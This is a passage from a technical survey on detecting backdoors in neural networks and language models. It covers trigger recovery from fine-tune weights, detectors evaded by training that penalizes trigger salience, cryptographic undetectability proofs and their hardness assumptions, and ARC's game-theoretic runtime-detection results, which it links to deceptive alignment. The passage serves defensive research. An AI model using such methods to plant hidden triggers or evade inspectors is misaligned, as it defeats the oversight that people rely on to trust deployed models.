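Most backdoors that researchers study in language models involve no cryptography. The attacker adds training examples in which a certain phrase comes before the bad behaviour, and the model learns the connection. Detectors often find these backdoors.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered parts of trigger phrases without running the suspect model. The backdoored models answered simple questions correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but agreed with the user after a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Khilar subtracted the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then measured how strongly the changes in the early layers acted on each token (a word or piece of a word).

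This ranking is nearly useless by itself, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions whatever the task. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore scored each token by how much its value differed from its usual value in a handful of clean fine-tuned models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152. Khilar then fixed the method before testing it on 14 new backdoored models from two families, and the top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14.

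In this setting, the inspector has the original model and can fine-tune clean copies of it for comparison, which provides something close to an honest distribution. A bank that receives a model Snoogle trained from scratch has no original model from which to make clean copies.

Khilar also tested the method against an attacker who penalized the model during training for making the trigger stand out. The method failed on all eight models, while the backdoor worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, so a detector that reported more candidates might catch it, though it might also raise more false alarms. The main tests all used models with at most about half a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards.

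Backdoors seem harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites a detector for adapters (small sets of added weights). Its AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes another method, TRACE, which compares a weight change with known harmful and harmless ones. Its AUC averaged 0.72, and it needed examples of backdoored models.

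Other detectors run the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that samples text from the model in the hope that it will repeat some of its poisoned training examples. The scanner then uses the model's outputs and attention to reconstruct the trigger. Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives.

The scanner depends on the model leaking something close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples from the model was related to the backdoor, and that sample wouldn't have activated it.

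A model's internal activity can also reveal a trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which fixed triggers switched the output from English to French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into many features, each rarely active. Some features separated prompts with triggers from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers found these features using triggers they already knew, which a bank couldn't do.

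### Why these successes don't refute the proofs

The theorems show that a supplier who uses a particular construction can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspector will find. They don't cover backdoors that attackers plant by other means, so detecting 36 of 41 of those doesn't contradict the theorems.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) explains why the two kinds of backdoor differ. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for deciding which inputs are triggers, and the rule affects training only through the labels on the training examples. If training succeeds, the model has learned to recognise triggers from labelled examples, so the training procedure is a learning algorithm for the rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run it too. An attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

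Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the secret was a random key that made learning the rule as hard as a standard lattice-style problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The 14 recovered triggers are not an instance of Kaneko's result, although Khilar presents them as one. Kaneko's theorem assumes a defender who already has labelled examples of triggers, and Kaneko says it concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. A bank scanning a new model usually has no such examples, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the bank will find even an ordinary backdoor.

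The theorem applies only if the secret rule enters training through the labels alone, whoever runs the training. It therefore also doesn't restrict a supplier that tampers with the random numbers or writes the weights itself, as Snoogle can.

### Which networks each result covers

"Computational" in this table means that the proof covers only efficient inspectors.

| Result | Network | Inspector's access | Grade of undetectability | Proof or measurement |
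|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Queries only | Black-box | Proof, if one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier | One hidden layer of random cosine units | All weights and training data | White-box | Proof, if CLWE is hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | All weights and training data | Computational, with an advantage that tends to zero | Proof, if sparse PCA is hard |
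| Kalavasis and colleagues, classifiers | Deep networks after obfuscation | All weights | White-box | Proof, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Kalavasis and colleagues, language models | Language models after obfuscation | All weights | White-box | Proof, if a steganographic function also exists |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer and whole-number inputs | All weights and unlimited computing power | Statistical, with an advantage that tends to zero | Proof without a hardness assumption; the key's value depends on lattice problems |
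| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers with fully connected final layers | All weights | Computational, compared with a noisy reference, with an advantage that tends to zero | Proof, if sparse PCA is hard; also measured against three detectors |
| Eggen and colleagues | Two standard types of trained image classifier | All weights, but no clean models for comparison | Conjectured only | Measurement against chosen defences |

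## How firm are the assumptions behind the proofs?

The collision backdoor needs no assumption to stay hidden. Every other undetectability proof in the table assumes that some mathematical problem is hard, and nobody has proved any of them hard. In the second half of 2026, AI systems overturned several long-standing beliefs about hardness, so each assumption needs to be re-examined.

### What fails with each assumption

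The signature backdoor relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist. If they didn't, anyone who read the model's code could forge a signature, and customers could make their own triggers instead of buying them from Snoogle. But Snoogle could still use a secret checksum to hide a backdoor from a bank that can only submit queries, because that method needs no unproven assumption.

Someone is more likely to break the particular signature scheme that Snoogle chose. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey of quantum-resistant cryptography, reports that Rainbow, a finalist in the US competition for new standards, was broken in 2022 by an attack that takes an average of 53 hours on a laptop. If its scheme were broken, Snoogle would have to switch to another, but the theorem would still hold.

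The Fourier backdoor relies on lattice problems being hard. Finding its key amounts to finding a lattice point close to a given target. A good enough lattice algorithm would give the bank the key, which would prove that the model wasn't honestly trained. A bank that keeps the weights of old models can inspect them again whenever algorithms improve.

By contrast, the collision backdoor would remain hidden if lattice problems were easy. But the bank would be worse off, because anyone could find good collisions, both in Snoogle's model and in honest models of the same type. Bogdanov and colleagues note that no key can have a strength above 1 against an outsider with unlimited computing power, because the outsider can find the key. The key would also lose its value as evidence, since anyone could compute one for an honestly generated first layer.

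A fast algorithm for sparse PCA would expose both the ReLU backdoor and the one that Choudhary and colleagues hid under noise. A fast algorithm for planted clique would only remove the main reason to believe sparse PCA is hard, because the known reduction turns clique problems into sparse PCA problems, not the reverse.

The proof for scrambled deep networks and language models relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, as does a theorem about recognising triggers as they arrive. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) combines obfuscation with a puncturable pseudorandom function, whose key can be given out in a form that doesn't work on one chosen input. It shows that no efficient defender can reliably recognise triggers in general circuits of polynomial size. If obfuscation turned out to be impossible, this proof would fail, but that wouldn't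 provide a working defence.

### Degrees of hardness

The assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the underlying problem is enough for a computationally undetectable backdoor. Cryptographers sometimes make a stronger assumption, subexponential hardness, which means that for some constant ε > 0, even an attacker with time 2^(n^ε) fails. The first construction of obfuscation from well-studied problems, which Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published in 2021, needs this stronger assumption.

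Planted clique is hard at most in the weaker sense. In a random network of n points, the largest fully linked set that occurs by chance has about 2 log₂ n points. Anyone can therefore detect a planted clique by checking every set slightly larger than that, which takes about n^(2 log₂ n) steps. This running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^(n^ε).

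### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger assumption still. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each mention at most three of them. The hypothesis is that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps for some constant δ > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic both proved this false in October 2026, which Fortnow and Gasarch described on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, as the week's big news.

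None of the backdoor proofs assumes the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent in the new algorithms' running time grows more slowly than n, which refutes the hypothesis, but faster than n^0.99 or any other power of n below 1. The algorithms are therefore far from polynomial time and don't contradict subexponential hardness. Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on a hypothesis from 1990, which rules out only algorithms that run in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) and remains plausible.

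The refutation could still have an indirect effect, because an attacker can rewrite a cryptographic problem as a 3-SAT puzzle and use the new algorithm. This only helps if the rewriting is compact. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that the gain disappears if a problem of size n needs about n log n variables. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, mentions that researchers have used the refutation to attack structured lattices in slightly subexponential time. The refutation doesn't help with planted clique, because the quasi-polynomial search is already much faster than the new algorithm.

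### Lattices in 2026

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that its Claude model could find mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms, including HAWK, a candidate for a quantum-resistant signature standard. The attack on HAWK doesn't affect the backdoor proofs. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that HAWK depends on the module lattice isomorphism problem, and that the attack doesn't carry over even to the related scheme Falcon, which depends on a different problem.

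A second result, in November, came closer to undermining these assumptions. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems, including versions of LWE, in quasi-polynomial time. It works on structured lattices, which have special algebraic properties that make cryptography more efficient (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). The Fourier and collision proofs assume that finding short vectors is hard in arbitrary lattices, so an algorithm for structured lattices doesn't undermine them.

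Anthropic found no faster classical attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no faster quantum attack on the unstructured ones. The same report has other findings that strengthen the theory of unstructured lattices, and CIRG consider these results together to be meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. This also gives some support to the backdoor proofs, although the evidence comes from one company's search.

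A third result does apply to unstructured lattices. Gao, Han and Hu (2026), in *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*, give classical algorithms that recover secrets in time 2^((1/2+o(1))n/ln ln n) for several families of LWE problems, including the one behind FrodoKEM, an unstructured encryption scheme. The divisor ln ln n grows slowly, from 1.9 at n = 1,000 to 2.6 at n = 1,000,000. The speed-up comes from the small secrets and errors that practical schemes use. The proofs that link LWE to arbitrary lattices require larger errors, and no source says whether the method extends to CLWE. Even if it did, the Fourier theorem would still hold, because this running time isn't polynomial.

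Two claims of a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems in general have caused alarm. Chen announced the first in April 2024. According to *Beyond LWE*, Chen withdrew the claim about LWE later that month, after Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step. The second claim concerned the dihedral coset problem, which is closely tied to lattices. The podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2026) said that it "made everyone freak out for about a week" in August before it appeared to fail. If either claim had been right, a bank with a large quantum computer could have looked for Fourier keys, but the algorithm would not have helped a bank with only ordinary computers.

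There is also new evidence in favor of the assumptions. In August, OpenAI's model proved that approximating the closest lattice point is hard even within a polynomial factor, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. It is unclear from the sources whether this result covers the factors used in the backdoor proofs, which are also polynomial but may be larger.

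### The December statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They didn't name the algorithms, but they said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, don't affect the US post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The announcement therefore gives no reason to doubt the lattice assumptions.

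The statement could matter for a signature backdoor such as van Harskamp's version with RSA signatures, if RSA is among the affected systems. It doesn't weaken the general theorem, which requires only that some secure one-way function exists.

Its effect on obfuscation is unclear. The constructions that Bogdanov and colleagues cite as well-founded use bilinear maps, which cryptographers normally build from elliptic curves. The new standards are meant to replace older cryptography, including elliptic curves, but the statement doesn't specify whether elliptic curves are affected.

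It also doesn't mention planted clique or sparse PCA. This is only weak reassurance, because the companies were testing cryptography that people use, and hardly anyone protects data with planted cliques. The belief that these two problems are hard comes from failed attempts to solve them and from proofs that certain kinds of algorithm can't solve them. Dias and Lima (2026) note in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* that the low-degree method, a popular way of predicting hardness from such proofs, has known counterexamples.

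### Hardness at a particular size

All these assumptions are asymptotic, meaning they describe how the difficulty grows as n increases without limit. They don't determine how long an attack takes on one particular network. For example, a quasi-polynomial time of n^(log₂ n) eventually falls below 2^(√n). But at n = 1,024, the first is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is out of reach, while the second is 2³², which takes a laptop seconds. The two are equal at n = 65,536.

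The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an extreme case. Dias and Lima calculated how many variables a 3-SAT problem would need before the new bound beat trying every combination. The answer is about 10³² if the unstated constant in the exponent is 2, and about 10¹²⁶ if it is 3, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They also traced the constants through one of OpenAI's proofs. For puzzles with a limited number of conditions per variable, the proof does not guarantee any gain until the number of variables and conditions takes more than a billion digits to write in binary.

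The attack on HAWK, by contrast, changes little in asymptotic terms because it still takes exponential time, but it roughly halves the bits of security. A key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take about 2⁶⁴.

Cryptographers therefore choose key sizes by estimating how many operations the best known attack needs and adding a margin. CIRG made such an estimate for the November attack on structured lattices and found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the current standards.

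Snoogle would need a similar estimate for its backdoor, and the proofs don't provide one. For the Fourier key that changes ten of 10,000 entries, the proof gives no practical assurance, because CLWE in ten dimensions is easy. Guessing which ten entries matter would take up to about 3 × 10³³ attempts, so the backdoor might be well hidden in practice, but no theorem rules out a faster method.

Collins and colleagues made the key more reliable, but this also weakened the guarantee. A more reliable key requires smaller errors in the half-integers, so the proof has to assume that it is hard to find even rougher approximations to the shortest lattice vectors, which is an easier problem.

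A small ReLU key can be easy to find. Suppose a network has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, and Snoogle has added 0.5 to the variance along a direction that covers five inputs equally. The weights attached to each of those inputs then have a variance of 1.1. In an honest network, the measured variance rarely exceeds 1.06 for any input, so the bank can find the five by measuring the variance for every input. If the direction covered 50 inputs, each variance would be only 1.01, and this test would fail, though a better test might succeed.

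The collision backdoor has a similar problem, but it affects only whether the key gives its holder an advantage over outsiders. The proof that outsiders can't find good collisions relies on the difficulty of lattice problems in at most as many dimensions as the first layer has outputs. The example with 100 outputs and 10,000 inputs therefore involves at most 100 dimensions, and in 2021 Léo Ducas, Marc Stevens and Wessel van Woerden found very short vectors in a 180-dimensional lattice. At that size, the theorem gives no practical assurance that outsiders would fail, although the limit on the inspector's advantage does apply to the same network.

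An inspector who finds nothing can attribute this to the theorem only if Snoogle's parameters were large enough, and Snoogle doesn't disclose them. It therefore makes sense for the bank to run the tests for small keys, which take little computation, despite the theorem. The bank can also make a backdoor harder to hide by keeping the input short, because a key can't change more entries than the input has. If the loan record has only five numbers, a Fourier key has at most five entries, and the bank can search for it directly.

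## Can a defender recognise the trigger when it arrives?

The bank can use runtime detection, which means waiting until a customer submits a record and checking only whether that record is a trigger, rather than judging the whole model. The 2022 theorems don't rule this out, because the distinguisher that Goldwasser and colleagues define receives a model but no suspicious input. The bank can't make a trigger for the signature backdoor, but it can recognise one that arrives by checking that it passes the verifier.

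Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) modelled runtime detection as a game between an attacker and a defender, and worked out when the defender can win. They did this partly as an analogy for AI systems that behave well only during training. ARC's companion post, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, calls judging a whole model "static" detection and judging a particular input "dynamic" detection.

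Flagging triggers is enough only if Snoogle can't act again afterwards. Christiano and colleagues assume that the attacker can modify the model only once. The bank then puts a detector in front of the model, and the two together form a new model that Snoogle has had no chance to tamper with. If Snoogle also runs the bank's servers or can install updates on them, it can tamper with the detector too. Snoogle is allowed to know how the detector works, though, because the attacker in the game knows the defender's strategy in advance.

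### The game

The model is a function that gives a yes-or-no answer to each string of n bits. The players agree on a class of functions F, such as everything that networks of a certain design can compute. The game then has five steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F.
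4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the pair.

The backdoored function f* is ε-valid if it differs from the original function f on the trigger x*, but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D. The defender wins if it accepts an honest pair, rejects a backdoored one, or receives a backdoored pair whose f* isn't ε-valid. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

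The defender gets the value of ε and the full description of one function, but never sees the other function. It can also draw any number of random inputs from D and see how the function it was given labels them.

In the bank example, the game is like a fraud in which a randomly chosen applicant bribes Snoogle before the model is finished. Snoogle delivers a model that approves this applicant but otherwise makes almost the same decisions as it would have without the bribe. The applicant submits an unaltered record, and the bank has to notice that something is wrong with the decision. Snoogle's profile-cleaning service doesn't fit the game because it alters records, so its triggers aren't random draws from D.

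The attacker may produce f* by any method, including writing the weights by hand, whereas earlier theoretical work on backdoors mostly assumed the attacker could only corrupt the training data. The restriction to yes-or-no functions matters less than it may seem because, as ARC points out, a defender can read a longer output one bit at a time.

### Why the trigger has to be random

If the attacker could pick the trigger, it would look for two functions in F that agree almost everywhere, then choose an input on which they disagree. Either function could then be the original, so the defender would have no reason to prefer one answer to the other.

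Drawing the trigger at random isn't enough if the attacker sees it too early. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with functions that each output 1 on a single n-bit string and 0 on all the others, where every input string is equally likely. Suppose the attacker sees the trigger x* before choosing the original function f. The attacker can then choose f to output 1 on x*, and the backdoored function f* to output 1 on a fresh random string. (A small adjustment handles the case where the two strings coincide.) The two functions disagree only on x* and one other string, so f* is ε-valid even for ε as small as 2/2ⁿ.

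The defender can't do better than guess, even with unlimited computation. Honest and backdoored pairs both consist of a function that outputs 1 at a random point and an unrelated random input. The attacker has removed an existing backdoor instead of inserting a new one, and nothing about the resulting function shows that x* used to be special.

In the actual game, the attacker must commit to f before seeing x*. Suppose f outputs 1 on the string a. The random trigger is almost never a, so f(x*) is 0, and the only function in the class that differs from f at x* is the one that outputs 1 there. The defender can therefore reject every pair in which the function outputs 1 on the input. This strategy fails only when the random input equals a, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

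### VC dimension

How often the defender can win depends on how flexible the class F is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. F shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs yes or no, some function in F produces those labels. The VC dimension of F is the size of the largest set it shatters.

Rules that approve everyone whose income is at least some threshold can shatter any single applicant, because a low threshold approves that person and a high one refuses them. They can't shatter two applicants, because no threshold approves someone who earns 20,000 and refuses someone who earns 50,000, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules with both a lower and an upper limit can label two applicants in all four ways. But with three applicants, they can't approve the poorest and the richest while refusing the one in between, so their VC dimension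 is 2. Scoring rules that add up weighted answers to 99 yes-or-no questions and compare the total with a cut-off have VC dimension 100.

The threshold rules also show how a rigid class restricts the attacker. Suppose f approves incomes of at least 30,000, and a randomly chosen applicant earns 20,000. To approve this applicant, the attacker has to lower the threshold to 20,000, which also approves everyone in between. If those people make up more than a share ε of applicants, the new rule isn't ε-valid. The attacker can therefore succeed only if the random applicant's income is very close to the original threshold, which happens with probability about 2ε. A more flexible class might let the attacker make an exception for one person, which the defender would then have to detect.

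### How often the defender can win

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve a confidence of

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε)),

and no better. Here Θ means that the chance of failure lies between two constant multiples of VC(F)·ε. The confidence never falls below one half, because the defender can always toss a coin. Their proof gives explicit constants: some strategy fails with probability below 15·VC(F)·ε, while no strategy can guarantee a failure rate below ½(VC(F) − 1)·ε, as long as these numbers are less than one half.

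The lower limit comes from an attacker who uses a shattered set. If the VC dimension is 100, the class shatters some set of 100 inputs. The attacker chooses a distribution that gives 99 of them a probability of ε each and the hundredth all the remaining probability. It labels the 99 by tossing coins, then flips the label of the one that becomes the trigger. The flipped label is still random, and the other labels don't help the defender detect the flip because the class allows every combination. The defender can therefore only guess when one of the 99 inputs arrives, and it fails half of those times. If ε is 0.001, these inputs arrive 9.9% of the time, so the failure rate is about 5%.

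### Relearning the function from its own outputs

The defender could win every time if it knew f(x′), where x′ is the input it received. The function's output on x′ equals f(x′) in an honest pair and is the opposite in a backdoored one. The defender doesn't have f, but even a backdoored function agrees with f almost everywhere, so its outputs on other inputs are good evidence of f(x′).

The strategy adapts a voting method from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022), where it was developed for a different problem. In one of the paper's examples, a loan applicant can change part of the bank's training data and wants one particular application approved. If the applicant can change k training examples, the bank splits the data into about 7k groups, so that at most a seventh of the groups contain a changed example. It then trains a model on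 each group and takes a majority vote.

In the game, the defender has a function instead of a fixed training set, so it can create new training sets whenever it wants:

1. Draw m − 1 random inputs from D and label them with the function received.
2. Use these examples to predict the label of x′, ignoring the function's own output on x′.
3. Repeat this r times with fresh samples.
4. Reject the pair if more than half of the predictions differ from the function's output on x′.

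Christiano and colleagues make the predictions with a method that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994. If the labels come from a function in F, the method is wrong about a new random input with probability at most VC(F)/m. The method takes exponential time, which this theorem allows.

When the pair is backdoored, a prediction can go wrong because the sample is contaminated, meaning that it includes an input on which f* and f disagree. The probability of contamination is at most (m − 1)·ε, which the defender keeps to one fifth by making m just larger than 1/(5ε). Since the r samples are independent, the probability that at least a quarter of them are contaminated is at most e^(−r/200), which shrinks quickly as r grows.

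A prediction can also be wrong when every label in the sample matches f, because a limited sample doesn't determine f completely. Repetition helps less with this error because all the votes concern the same x′, and some inputs may be hard to predict from almost any sample. The proof therefore uses only the expected share of wrong votes. If that share is at most VC(F)/m, the probability that a quarter or more of the votes are wrong is at most 4·VC(F)/m. The trigger must be random for this step, because the prediction method has no accuracy guarantee for an input that the attacker picked for being hard to predict.

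If fewer than a quarter of the votes are contaminated and fewer than a quarter fail for lack of information, the majority is right. In an honest pair, contamination can't occur, so the defender fails only if more than half of the predictions are wrong, which has probability at most 2·VC(F)/m. The coin toss makes the two kinds of pair equally likely, so the overall chance of failure is at most 3·VC(F)/m, plus a term that vanishes as r grows. Since m is larger than 1/(5ε), this is below 15·VC(F)·ε.

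### A worked example

Suppose the backdoored version of the scoring rule with VC dimension 100 disagrees with the original on at most one input in a million. Each sample contains 200,000 inputs. At most 20% of samples are contaminated, and a prediction from an uncontaminated sample is wrong at most 0.05% of the time. The defender fails on at most 0.1% of honest pairs and 0.2% of backdoored ones, or about 0.15% overall. With 2,000 repetitions, the extra term adds only 0.002 percentage points.

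That requires 400 million inputs, more than most banks could collect, although the model itself supplies the labels. If each sample instead contains 100,000 inputs, at most 10% of the samples are contaminated, and by the same argument about 220 repetitions are enough. This reduces the total to 22 million inputs but raises the bound on the probability of failure to 0.3%.

The failure rate also means something different in a bank than in the game, where half of all pairs are backdoored. Suppose the bank uses the larger samples and processes a million applications a year with an honest model. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms. Employees could review that many by hand, but the bank couldn't treat any one alarm as proof of fraud.

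Suppose the functions may disagree on one input in a thousand. To keep contamination at 20%, each sample can contain only 200 inputs, which is too few to reliably learn a rule with VC dimension 100. The bound on the failure rate is then 150%, so it guarantees nothing. A larger sample doesn't help, because 200,000 inputs would include about 200 on which the functions disagree. The defender can still achieve a 50% failure rate by tossing a coin, and the shattered-set attack shows that no strategy can guarantee a rate below 5%, so the best achievable rate is between 5% and 50%.

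The bank's accuracy test has a margin of about one percentage point, so it would also miss a change to 0.1% of decisions. For this scoring rule, the theorem guarantees better results than a coin toss only if ε is below about 0.03%, so it doesn't help against a backdoor that affects 0.1% of applicants.

Rarer backdoors are easier to catch because an attacker who may change almost nothing else has to make the trigger an exception to the pattern that the function follows everywhere else. Christiano and colleagues describe such a function as "strange". The defender learns a more "normal" function from the strange function's outputs and checks whether the two agree on x′. An attacker who can change many decisions can instead hide the trigger in a new pattern, for example by lowering an income threshold so that a whole group of people is approved.

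### Averaging over nearby functions

The defender can also look for a more normal function without relearning one from examples. Christiano and colleagues describe a strategy that picks a random function h from the neighbourhood of the function received, f′, and rejects the pair if h and f′ disagree on x′. It chooses h with probability proportional to

P(h)·e^(−m·|h − f′|),

where |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which the two functions disagree, and P is a weighting of the functions in F that the defender fixes in advance. The number m now controls how closely the choice concentrates around f′.

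The neighbourhood must be small enough that h usually agrees with f, but large enough that it hardly matters whether it is centred on f or f*. Replacing f with an ε-valid f* changes the probability of any h by a factor of at most e^(2mε). With m = 1/ε, this bound is about 7.4, however the attacker chose f*. For a suitable P, the chance of failure is at most a constant times VC(F)·ε·log(1/(VC(F)·ε)), only slightly worse than for the voting strategy. In the example with one disagreement in a million, the logarithm is about 9.

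This strategy needs only one random function, whereas voting needs hundreds or thousands of rounds of learning. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender could approximate it for a neural network by making small random changes to the weights. The strategy also lets the bank measure how often nearby functions disagree with its own model. If they rarely disagree, the bank gets a guarantee for that model that may be much better than the worst case for the whole class.

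### Large networks

A guarantee for the particular model would be valuable because, according to ARC, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. If a network with a million weights has a VC dimension of a million, the voting theorem guarantees better results than a coin toss only when ε is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Each sample then has to contain more than 6 million inputs. In practice, networks often learn from far fewer examples than VC theory requires. ARC notes that the voting strategy would benefit from this because it works by learning, and Kaneko calls VC bounds loose at the scale of current language models. But a bank that uses smaller samples for this reason is relying on experience with learning algorithms rather than on the theorem.

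The bank might prefer to relearn the model using a simpler class of functions with a smaller VC dimension. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes that f belongs to the class, and a simpler class may contain only approximations to f. Research on poisoned training data suggests how much accuracy the bank could lose. When some function in the class fits the uncorrupted data perfectly, Hanneke and colleagues show that the best achievable error is proportional to the VC dimension times the share of examples that the attacker can change. When no function fits perfectly, an attacker can make a deterministic learner err about twice as often as the best function in the class.

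Random choices help only up to a point. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved that the lowest achievable excess error, measured against the best function in the class, is about the square root of the product of the VC dimension and the corrupted share. Their learner picks a function at random, with exponentially lower probability for functions that make more errors, much like the neighbourhood strategy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a VC dimension of 100 and a corrupted share of one in a million give an excess error of 1%, compared with 0.01% when a perfect fit exists. If the same happens in runtime detection, a bank that checks a complicated model against a simpler one could face many more false alarms, even if the backdoor is extremely rare.

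## Which models can be defended with limited computation?

The voting strategy relies on a prediction method that takes exponential time, so no bank could run it on records of realistic length. Christiano and colleagues therefore also study defenders limited to polynomial time. They prove that these defenders can protect some classes of function but not one very broad class. The question remains open for many classes in between.

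### Defending by learning

As before, inputs have n bits, δ is the failure rate, and ε is the share of inputs on which the attacker may change the function's output. A class F is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ), some detection strategy wins the game with probability at least 1 − δ and runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. The definition must limit ε because even a defender with unlimited computing power fails against backdoors that change the output on too many inputs.

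The standard definition of efficient learning has a similar form. In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which an algorithm receives random inputs labelled by an unknown function f from F. With high probability ("probably"), it must output a hypothesis that disagrees with f on only a small share of inputs ("approximately"). F is efficiently PAC learnable if one algorithm does this for every f in F and every distribution of inputs, in time polynomial in n and in the inverses of the allowed error and failure probability. The hypothesis may lie outside F, as long as a computer can evaluate it quickly.

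The scoring rules from the previous section can be defended with limited computation. Linear programming can efficiently find weights and a cut-off that fit all the examples, and a rule that fits enough random examples is probably close to the true one.

Every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The defender votes as before, but makes each prediction with the efficient learner. To keep the total failure rate below δ, it sets the learner's error and failure probability to δ/12 each, so each prediction is wrong with probability at most δ/6. If δ is 1%, that is at most 1 in 600, and 922 votes are enough to handle contaminated samples. The polynomial p ensures that ε is small enough for the learner to get all the examples it needs without often drawing an input on which the two functions disagree.

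The proof requires the original function f to be learnable, but it never uses the assumption that the backdoored function f* belongs to the same class. Suppose Snoogle takes an ordinary scoring rule, adds an exception for one random applicant, and obfuscates the result. The bank can ignore the code, relearn the scoring rule from the model's outputs, and notice that the model's decision on that applicant doesn't fit the rule. Snoogle can defeat this defence only if the original function is hard to learn.

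### Defending without learning

A defender doesn't always need to learn the function. Christiano and colleagues show this in the random oracle model, an idealised setting in which every program can consult the same huge table of random bits. They use a class of functions with one function for each n-bit key K. To evaluate that function on an input x, a program looks up the bit listed under K followed by x.

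Any two of these functions are unrelated, so they disagree on about half of all inputs. An attacker who may change a function's output on only a tiny fraction of inputs can't replace one with another, so the defender can win by accepting everything. But a learner gains nothing from examples unless it finds the key K, and trying a wrong key reveals nothing about the right one. Christiano and colleagues prove that no learner running in 1.5ⁿ steps succeeds.

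This defence works only because the rules leave the attacker no way to plant a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues fix this by letting each function include one exception, a specified input and its output. The attacker can then always plant a backdoor, but the function's description lists the exception, so the defender only has to check whether the given input matches it. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the example is still "somewhat contrived".

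The proof also depends on the oracle. A program could store its own table of coin tosses, but the table would take up exponential space. A more practical substitute is a pseudorandom function, an efficient function whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without its secret key. The proof doesn't carry over directly, because two keys might happen to give nearly identical functions, which would again give the attacker a legal move. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that if one-way functions exist, some class of efficiently computable functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof.

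### Pseudorandom functions with a hole

Boolean circuits compute their output through a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. The attacker in their proof changes the circuit's output on a single input, and no efficient defender can do noticeably better than chance.

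The attack uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. The owner of the full key K can make a punctured key for any chosen input x*. The punctured key gives the right output on every other input, but the output at x* looks like a random bit to anyone who has only the punctured key.

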